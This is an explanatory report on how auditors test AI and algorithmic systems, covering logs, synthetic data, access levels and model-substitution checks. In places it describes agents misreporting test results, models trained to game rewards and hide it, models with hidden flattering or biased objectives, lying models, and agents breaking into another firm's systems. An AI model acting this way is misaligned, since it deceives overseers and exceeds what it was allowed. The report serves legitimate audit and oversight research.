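The training data also revealed a problem that was not visible in the code or the model file. Only 52 people in the data, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores, which counted against them.

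The journalists found a script in the source code that tests whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used this script. Moodle's code likewise contains learning algorithms that Moodle never runs. An auditor who finds a safeguard in the code still needs evidence that someone used it.

WIRED and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the system "discriminates based on ethnicity and gender". The test with two copies is direct evidence for gender, but the evidence for ethnicity is less direct because it relies on language as a proxy. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights had found that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin, and Rotterdam itself came to regard the language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

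Lighthouse Reports didn't have the outcomes of past investigations, so it couldn't calculate error rates for different groups, which Amsterdam later did for Smart Check. The journalists could show that being female raised a person's score, but not whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. Their results also apply only to the model in use in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70 per cent of the variables were the same as in the model for 2017 and 2018.

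### Real and synthetic test data

Auditors of Moodle also have trouble finding data with known outcomes. Realistic records exist only on live sites, and because these records are private, auditors need permission to use them. Moodle can export whole courses, but not in anonymous form. Fernsel and colleagues warn that removing private details can also remove information the model needs for training.

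Even with permission, one university may have too few students from a minority group to measure the model's recall for that group precisely. If ten students in the group dropped out and the model found six of them, its true recall for the group could plausibly be from 26 to 88 per cent. Combining data from several universities would enlarge the sample, but it would still leave out people who never got into university, and access to higher education is unequal.

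*Synthetic data* are artificial records that imitate real ones. Fernsel and colleagues suggest using them when privacy rules block access or data on minorities are scarce. Synthetic data suited Rotterdam's model because each person was a single row in a table. The journalists used a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical model that imitates the distribution of each variable and the correlations between variables. They also had to build in more than 130 rules, such as one requiring a parent to have at least one child. The generator broke one rule, so they discarded 137 rows. The synthetic data scored 85.58 per cent for similarity to the real data. Other people can use them to repeat the tests without seeing anyone's real record.

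Most of the tests gave similar results on the real and synthetic data, but one comparison was reversed. Women were more likely than men to count as high risk in the real data, while men were slightly more likely to in the synthetic data, although changing only a person's gender to female still clearly raised the score. The synthetic records were good enough to show how the model reacts to a change in one input, but they misrepresented how often it flags each group. They also couldn't have settled a claim about accuracy, because the outcomes would have been synthetic too.

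Moodle's data are much harder to imitate, because a student's record is spread over several linked tables. An enrolment refers to a user and an enrolment method, which refers to a course and a role. Events also have to be in the right order, so a student has to enrol before posting in a forum, and a reply has to come after the message it answers. A generator that treats each row separately would produce replies to messages that don't exist. Even if every link were valid, the invented students would have to lose interest in a course the way real dropouts do, or the test would measure the generator's assumptions.

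Fernsel and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to fake such data at the scale needed to test a model. They base this judgment on the structure of the data and don't report trying it. Auditors of Moodle also usually lack a real data set on which to base the synthetic one, which the journalists in Rotterdam had. Auditors could instead generate only the finished indicators, with one row per student, and feed these to a trained model. But that would bypass the code that calculates the indicators, so any errors in it would go unnoticed.

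## Logs as evidence

Rotterdam's source code included a test for bias, but only the city's own confirmation established that nobody had used it. A *log*, an automatic record of what a system did and when, could have shown directly whether anyone had used the test. Logs are often the only evidence of individual decisions, since nobody watches while a model scores thousands of students or an agent sends emails at night.

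### What a useful entry holds

A log consists of entries, usually one per event. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft logging standard circulated by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), an entry can contain the time, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity level.

What a log entry should include depends on the claim. For one prediction by a dropout model, an auditor would want the student's indicators, the model version, the score and the threshold. With the indicators and the right version, the auditor can rerun the model and see whether it gives the same score. If the entry omits the version, a different score could mean that the entry is false, or only that the university has retrained the model since.

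For an AI agent, the entry also needs the action, its *arguments* (the values that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient) and the authority for it. Zhao and colleagues give an example from their invented firm, whose agent emails documents to people outside:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Whether the approval came before the email |
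| Shared identifier | tx-19 | Which entries in other systems' logs concern the same email |
| Agent version | doc-agent/2.4.1 | Whether the documentation describes this agent |
| Action | Send email | Whether the agent had permission to send email at all |
| Arguments | Recipient's address, hash of the attachment | Whether the approval covered this email |
| Authority | Grant g-5531 from the authorization server | Whether the grant exists and was valid |

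Without the arguments, the log entry would be the same whether the email went to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper. Zhao and colleagues point out that AIMS, a draft internet standard for agents' identities and permissions, omits the arguments from its seven minimum audit fields.

The authority for an action can pass through several agents. A person may instruct a planning agent, which gives part of the work to a second agent, which calls a tool. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that systems that keep only the most recent caller discard the information needed to judge whether the chain of delegation gave the final agent the authority it used.

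### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log, throughout its lifetime, events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment delayed these rules but did not otherwise change them.

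The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant. A provider of an admissions model could argue that logging errors and changes in the input data is enough to monitor risks, and leave out individual scores. An auditor then could not compare the scores with students' later results.

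Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers. Who holds the logs therefore depends on who runs the system. A university that hosts its own software will have them, but if a vendor runs the software as an online service, the vendor may hold them. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, so an auditor can start with the instructions when deciding what to request.

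Many claims can't be checked if logs are kept for only six months. If a university logs a dropout warning in October and deletes it in April, the prediction is gone before an auditor can see whether the student returned the following autumn. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably requires the university to keep its logs longer, but the Act doesn't specify how much longer.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

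Two standards should make these duties more specific, but neither was final by late September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, supplies the technical foundation for logging in AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and relates it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). If the EU cites prEN 18229-1 in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers.

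ISO/IEC 24970 entered stage 50.20, the formal vote on the final draft, on 28 August 2026, according to an ISO record cited by Zhao and colleagues. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its status on 29 September was "under approval". CEN's page for that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

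The European draft could require some providers to keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum. If a system might cause irreversible harm, its provider would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would apply to a dropout predictor only if the provider treats a lost university place as irreversible.

Under the 2025 draft of the international standard, providers choose which events to log based on risk. The log may therefore omit an event that the provider considers harmless, even if an auditor later needs a record of it. But the provider must explain its criteria in the technical documentation, along with the precision of the timestamps and what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor can use these explanations to predict where the log will have gaps.

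### Hash chains and signatures

Many systems protect their logs with a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the function that calculates hashes, then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Suppose someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100 entries. This changes h₄₀, which changes h₄₁, and so on to the end, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch. But anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes too. The usual defence is to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. If the auditee rewrites the chain afterwards, it will no longer match this *checkpoint*.

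A *digital signature* links a log to whoever wrote it. The writer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. The auditor has to obtain the public key independently, because a forger could sign a false log with their own secret key and supply the matching public key.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a receipt for each decision to allow or deny a request to an AI system. A valid signature doesn't prove that the model ran or that the policy code worked correctly. The signer can also keep two conflicting versions of the log and show them to different people, who won't notice unless they compare their copies.

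A crash can also erase entries not yet written to disk. Beshane measured how much preventing this slows the system. When the prototype answered each request without waiting for the disk, it handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 240 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Building and signing a summary of 100,000 records took only 97 milliseconds, so most of the slowdown came from the disk, not the cryptography. A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for an agent that sends a few emails an hour, but the operator of a busy service may risk losing some entries to avoid it.

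### Integrity, completeness and truth

Hash chains and signatures protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that its entries have not changed since they were written. A log is *complete* if it has an entry for every relevant event, and *true* if its entries correctly describe what happened.

A log can have integrity without being complete or true. If a university's server skips entries when it is overloaded, the remaining entries can still form a valid hash chain. If a programming error puts last year's model version in every entry, the log may be complete and unaltered but false. Whether an entry is true also depends on how an auditor interprets it. Suppose an agent writes "all tests passed" when a test has failed, and the log records this message. The entry is a true record of what the agent wrote, but an auditor would be wrong to use it as evidence that the tests passed.

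The terminology isn't settled, which can mislead buyers. The European draft takes its definition of integrity, "property of accuracy and completeness", from an older security standard. A vendor that promises "log integrity" might therefore mean all three properties or only that it uses a hash chain, so an auditor has to ask which.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues consider their invented firm in five states of evidence, A to E, to show how the available records determine the verdict. The claim is still that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a person had already approved a grant for that recipient and attachment, as policy P-7 requires.

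In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which does not record what the agent sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

State B adds the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway for email tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that user alvarez had approved grant g-5531. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it one second after that. The gateway calculated the attachment's hash itself, and it matches the hash in the grant. This email complied with P-7, but to support the claim about March, the auditor still has to match every other delivery to a grant.

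State C concerns tx-23, which went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window but no reference to a grant. The gateway delivered the email. The server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email. This contradicts the March claim. It shows that the approval P-7 requires did not exist, but not that alvarez objected to sending the document.

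In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the shared identifier. The firm also lost an hour of the server's log while moving data to new storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable because the missing hour of the log may have included a grant.

State E includes a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes every check. The log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 covers only what the agent sent, so the verdict on this email is also undecidable. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could settle it.

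States C and D give the firm an incentive to lose a log that contradicts its claim, since it does better if the log is missing. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when records are missing, but want auditors to report a lost log as a separate finding. That discourages firms from losing unfavorable logs only if the finding has consequences. For a high-risk system, losing logs within the required period could itself breach Article 19 or 26(6). For other systems, a customer could write a penalty for missing logs into the contract. The penalty would not require treating a lost log as proof that an approval was missing.

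### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues conclude that an auditor can support a claim like this one only under three conditions:

1. *Coverage*: evidence from outside the audited party rules out an unrecorded violation. An independent record of every relevant action can do this.
2. *Approval bound to the arguments*: an independent record shows that a person approved this action with these arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment.
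3. *Completeness beyond integrity*: the auditor tests separately whether entries are missing, and doesn't infer from an intact hash chain that none are.

The conditions follow from the proof that no sound rule can return "supported" when two possible histories leave identical records and the claim is true in only one of them. We can derive each condition by taking a history in which the claim is true and finding a second one with the same records in which it is false. If only the agent logs its emails, the second history can include an extra email that had no grant and that the agent didn't log. If only the agent records approvals, the second history can be one in which nobody gave one of the recorded approvals. If the agent's log has a hash chain, the agent can have omitted an email before creating the chain, and the chain and any checkpoint of it will still verify.

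These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, an email might bypass the gateway. Whether the gateway's log is independent also depends on whom the auditor is auditing. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so logs from the firm's other teams count as independent. That works for an internal auditor. An outside auditor who doubts the firm as a whole has less reason to trust three logs that all belong to it, and may need evidence from a recipient or an outside mail provider. Financial auditors similarly ask third parties to confirm transactions.

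One grant for a defined batch of documents and a named recipient can meet the second condition, and it is just as checkable as approving every email separately. Zhao and colleagues warn that requiring separate approvals may encourage people to rely on the agent and approve automatically.

### Can a reader spot a false record?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the records of real coding agents. The *harness*, the software that runs an agent by passing messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the record of the run. An auditor who relies on that record therefore depends on the harness having recorded the run accurately.

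The researchers first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had a log that the framework wrote and could add to but not change, and the other thirteen had neither kind of record. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the relevant lines of code. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, although it gave partial credit to a fourth. No human annotator checked this result. On other properties, annotators agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases. This was one case short of the researchers' standard of 80 per cent, so they drew no conclusions about those properties.

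Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because the records were already false when the harness calculated the hashes.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

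To find out whether a careful reader would notice a false record, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. Three models and a panel of 20 people judged the originals and the copies without seeing them side by side:

| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
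| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues consider Claude the best reader, although it detected only about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more, but mostly because it flagged records so readily. If one record in 20 were false, only about 10 per cent of the records Gemini flagged would actually be false, compared with about 34 per cent for Claude.

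The records were still useful. The models correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the records, but in at most 17 per cent when they had only the finished code. The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of what it quoted came from something other than the agent's own words. An auditor can therefore use a model to find out what probably happened in a run, but shouldn't rely on the model's assessment that the record is reliable.

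The proof by Zhao and colleagues applies to readers as well as formal rules, so no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace. A better model might still notice more contradictions within a record.

### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second record, a *ledger*, that the harness could not write to. They ran each agent in a controlled environment where a separate process logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been added or changed.

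In the main test, the researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before collecting any records. They then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5, which produced 84 records, and altered copies of 66 of them. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, all 19 additions and 16 of 17 changes. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records for invented or changed content. It flagged 15 of them for missing calls, which SWE-agent had in fact left out. Although there were no false alarms in the 84 records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent.

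An earlier test shows why it matters that the rules came first. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations in records from five harnesses, but with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause. After seeing the records, the researchers widened the exceptions, and only one false alarm remained. An auditor who applies the method to a new kind of record should therefore expect to adjust the rules first and then test them on records that were not used to adjust them.

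The ledger has to cover both the messages and the programs. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a harness report failed tests as successful, both to the model and in its record. The messages in the ledger repeated the false report, but the ledger also held the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs. The ledger doesn't contain everything the programs printed, so it can't confirm every detail of a record.

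The main weakness is that Dai and colleagues assume the ledger's operator is honest. In many audits the operator is the auditee, and a company that controls both the harness and the ledger could alter both so that they agree. The researchers also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and these matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could use such copies to check a dishonest operator's ledger if the model provider is a separate company and keeps them. The copies cover only the exchanges with the model, not what the agent then did on the operator's computers.

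Storage is a smaller obstacle. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each version.

The study covers only coding agents, working on 14 tasks for at most seven minutes each. A ledger like this one would show that an agent had contacted a bank or a mail server, but an auditor would probably still need the bank's or server's own record to establish the result.

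### Privacy and retention

A complete log can be intrusive. The log of a dropout predictor may contain a detailed history of each student's behaviour, and a mail gateway's log shows who wrote to whom. An independent record puts some of this information in a second place, where someone else could misuse or lose it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft standards, explains that organisations aren't expected to keep all logs indefinitely under the international draft. The draft allows third parties access only if they have permission, can store the logs securely and will delete them when they no longer need them.

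Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs. To check policy P-7, the gateway has to keep the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, but not the message or the attachment. This protects privacy but limits later audits. If someone asks a year later whether the agent disclosed confidential information in its messages, the gateway's log will be of little use.

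Hashes can replace some of the sensitive content in a log. Beshane's prototype stores a hash that covers the user's request instead of the request itself. Nobody can read the request from the log, but if the user later produces the original, an auditor can confirm that it matches. Hashing doesn't hide information well when there are few possible values. Anyone with a list of a university's student numbers could calculate the hash of each one and find out which student an entry refers to.

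An auditor also has to distinguish entries that the operator deleted on schedule from entries that never existed. One solution is to build the hash chain from hashes of each entry's contents and store the contents separately. When the retention period ends, the operator can delete the contents without breaking the chain, and the auditor can still count the entries.

An organisation can also set different retention periods for different fields, depending on which claims it wants to be able to prove. A university could delete students' detailed indicators after six months but keep each score, model version and date for two years, under a code that only the registry can link to a student. After six months, an auditor could still compare the scores with actual dropouts, but could no longer rerun the model to check a score that a student disputes.

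## Querying and inspecting a system: what each level of access can reveal

An auditor can recheck a student's dropout score only by running the model that produced it, so the university or its vendor has to provide some way of reaching that model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what it lets an auditor see and do. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, use the same three main levels:

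| Access | What the auditor gets | Example with a dropout predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Score past students and count the dropouts the model misses |
| White-box | Also the weights and internal computations, and the ability to train the model further | Read how much each indicator raises the predicted risk |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data, details of deployment and internal test results | Check whether the training data include part-time students |

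Outside-the-box access doesn't include the other two. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

White-box access matters most for models too large to understand by reading their weights. An auditor can examine the *activations*, the intermediate values that a neural network computes to produce an output. The auditor can also calculate *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when an input or weight changes slightly. Gradients can guide the search for inputs that make the system fail, which a black-box auditor has to find by trial and error. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples, can bring back harmful abilities that the developer's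 safety training had suppressed.

Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers it gives conservative and liberal users. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to predict from the chatbot's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably has no information to base different answers on, although a better classifier might still find some.

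Some arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. *Grey-box* access reveals part of what happens inside, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. With *de facto white-box* access, the auditor can run any computation on the model but can't copy its weights. Outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may have full white-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

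### What an audit interface must offer

A public chat window gives black-box access, but it is a poor tool for an audit. An auditor needs an interface that accepts inputs they choose, because past cases may include few part-time students and no pairs of students who differ only in gender. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that chosen inputs let an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, even before the system's release.

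The interface should return a result for every input, not just summary scores, because an average can hide which group has most of the errors. It should also return the model's score as well as the resulting flag, because the flag alone doesn't show how close a student was to the threshold. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the public interfaces of 11 language model providers in March 2025. Seven returned at least some word probabilities and four returned none. Outputs that help an auditor can also help someone trying to copy the model, and several major providers had by then removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's complete probabilities.

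Each result should include a version identifier, and the version must not change during the test. If a university retrains its model halfway through, the auditor's recall figure will be an average over two models and may not be accurate for either.

The auditor also needs to know and control the settings. These include the threshold for a dropout predictor, and hidden instructions, output filters and the *temperature* (how much the answers vary at random) for a chatbot. An auditor who can query only the finished product can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Testing only under special settings reveals little about the system people use, so it makes sense to start with the settings in real use and then change them one at a time. Moodle's dropout predictor has no interface for doing this.

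Finally, the interface must allow enough queries to test the claim. The number needed depends on the claim, and a limit designed for ordinary users may be too low.

### How many students a fairness test needs

Suppose a provider claims that its dropout predictor has the same recall for two groups. The auditor wants to detect a difference if recall is 80 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other. Cen and Alur propose treating audits like this as hypothesis tests. The auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that recall is equal, and rejects it only if the results would be unlikely under equal recall.

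The auditor chooses two rates beforehand. At a *significance level* of 5 per cent, the test will wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time when recall is equal. With a *power* of 80 per cent, it will detect the ten-point gap 80 per cent of the time when that gap exists. A standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of actual dropouts needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

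Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.7, the auditor needs 294 dropouts per group. If one student in five drops out, each group must have about 1,470 students. The numbers grow quickly as the gap narrows:

| Recall in the two groups | Gap | Dropouts per group | Students per group |
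| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 82 | 410 |
| 80% and 70% | 10 points | 294 | 1,470 |
| 80% and 75% | 5 points | 1,094 | 5,470 |
| 80% and 78% | 2 points | 6,510 | 32,550 |
| 80% and 79% | 1 point | 25,583 | 127,915 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) derives the same growth for black-box audits in which the model's owner helps prove the result. If the auditor can control the random choices of a program that generates test cases, halving the gap only doubles the number of cases needed. But that wouldn't help measure recall, because generated students have no real outcomes.

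Unlimited queries wouldn't help if there are too few dropouts. The auditor has to query the model about only 294 dropouts in each group, but someone must have followed about 1,470 students to find them. With 100 dropouts per group, the test would miss a ten-point gap about 63 per cent of the time. An auditor who tests many groups also has to allow for false alarms. If the model treats every group alike, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

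Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the model is fair. Cen and Alur point out that a hypothesis test can reject the null hypothesis but never confirm it. They suggest that a regulator could instead presume a system non-compliant until evidence shows that the gap is below some tolerance. If true recall is 80 per cent in both groups, showing that the gap is below ten points takes about 275 dropouts per group, at the same significance level and power.

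A test whose null hypothesis is that a tool complies needs about as much data as one whose null hypothesis is that it doesn't, but the two give the provider opposite incentives. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without specifying a null hypothesis. If the auditor starts from compliance, the employer benefits from releasing as little data as possible, whereas if the auditor starts from non-compliance, the employer has to supply enough data to show that the tool complies.

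### Where Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, which lets them query the trained model and see how it behaves. Access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's structure without its weights doesn't show this, because each is compatible with many different trained models. Black-box access also reveals relatively little about the provider's technology, and auditors can reuse a black-box test after the developer changes the model's internal design.

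Casper and colleagues note that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so black-box tests can miss rare failures such as a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying. A developer who knows the test can correct the outputs for the tested inputs and leave the underlying flaw in place. Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need white-box and outside-the-box access.

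The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, because it can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful. They disagree about how much access an ordinary audit should include. Cen and Alur want a standard procedure that works on many systems, with more access when a particular test requires it. They think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues expect that deeper access generally makes an audit more thorough, and think technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low.

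They also have different claims in mind. Cen and Alur's main example concerns rates, such as the shares of men and women whom a hiring tool selects, which an auditor can estimate from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen queries produce no failure, a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for interpreting a model's internals are unreliable, so white-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find such failures.

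The papers conflict on one point, which is whether black-box audits reliably show how a system would behave in practice. Cen and Alur write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior. This is too strong, because a provider can answer the auditor with a different model or change the outputs during the test. Cen and Alur themselves suggest future work on ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

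### Experiments on the value of access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could discover an objective deliberately trained into a language model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which did not find the objective, could only query the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection for other software.

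This result suggests that deeper access helps, but only four teams took part. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with only an API. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the successful teams had both.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the behaviour.

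With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts for one of three techniques: starting the audited model's reply for it, having it continue plain text, or having it write the user's next message. White-box tools helped with some models, but never as much as the best black-box tools. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

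AuditBench doesn't refute the case for white-box access. An auditor with the weights can use every black-box technique too, so the extra access need not reduce performance. The agent often used its tools badly or followed false leads, which a more capable investigator might avoid. The agent also lacked the training data that the successful human teams had. The best black-box tools require control over how the model receives its text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. The experiment therefore supports providing a good audit interface as much as it supports black-box access.

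Goyal and colleagues measured how the value of access depends on the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied access to the audited model, the number of queries, and the size of the auditing network, which they used as a measure of computing power.

For fairness, the auditing networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

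The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no predictions, the auditing network's AUROC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the activations from the layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. Activations from the layer closest to the input added a further 0.05, probably because that layer retains information about the input that later layers lose.

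In the third task, the auditing networks had to recognise lies by four large language models. With 3,000 conversations but no activations, they reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one layer of activations, they reached 0.92 from only 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000. Further layers added very little. But even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. An auditor who doesn't know in advance how a model might lie should therefore expect much weaker results from activations than the best figures here.

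Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Reports based on evidence from inside another model cited about ten pieces of evidence each, compared with about four in reports based on the text itself. But reviewers rated them lower on how well they tied their claims to the passage (3.25 out of 5, compared with 4.52). When Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage, 39 of the 60 reports were still largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Interpreting a policy passage doesn't require evidence from inside a model, so these results are weak evidence about audits of models themselves. They do suggest that readers should check whether internal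 evidence is relevant before trusting a report that cites it.

### Is the system under test the one in use?

Even a perfect test is of little use if the auditor runs it on the wrong system. Providers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. They may also *quantise* a model (store its weights less precisely) to make it cheaper to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, with the same settings, and compares the two sets of answers. Their measure of the distance between the sets is

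D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and E is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same *token*, a word or part of a word. If the models are the same, answers should resemble each other as much between the sets as within them, and D should be near zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the sets and recalculate it.

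The test had a median power of 77 per cent against changes such as quantisation when it used ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial APIs for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. At a 5 per cent significance level, the test would flag only one or two by chance.

The problem may be worse among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 APIs from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84 per cent of the time through the official API, but about 37 per cent through the resellers. The three services were popular ones, not a random sample, so the failure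 rate may differ elsewhere.

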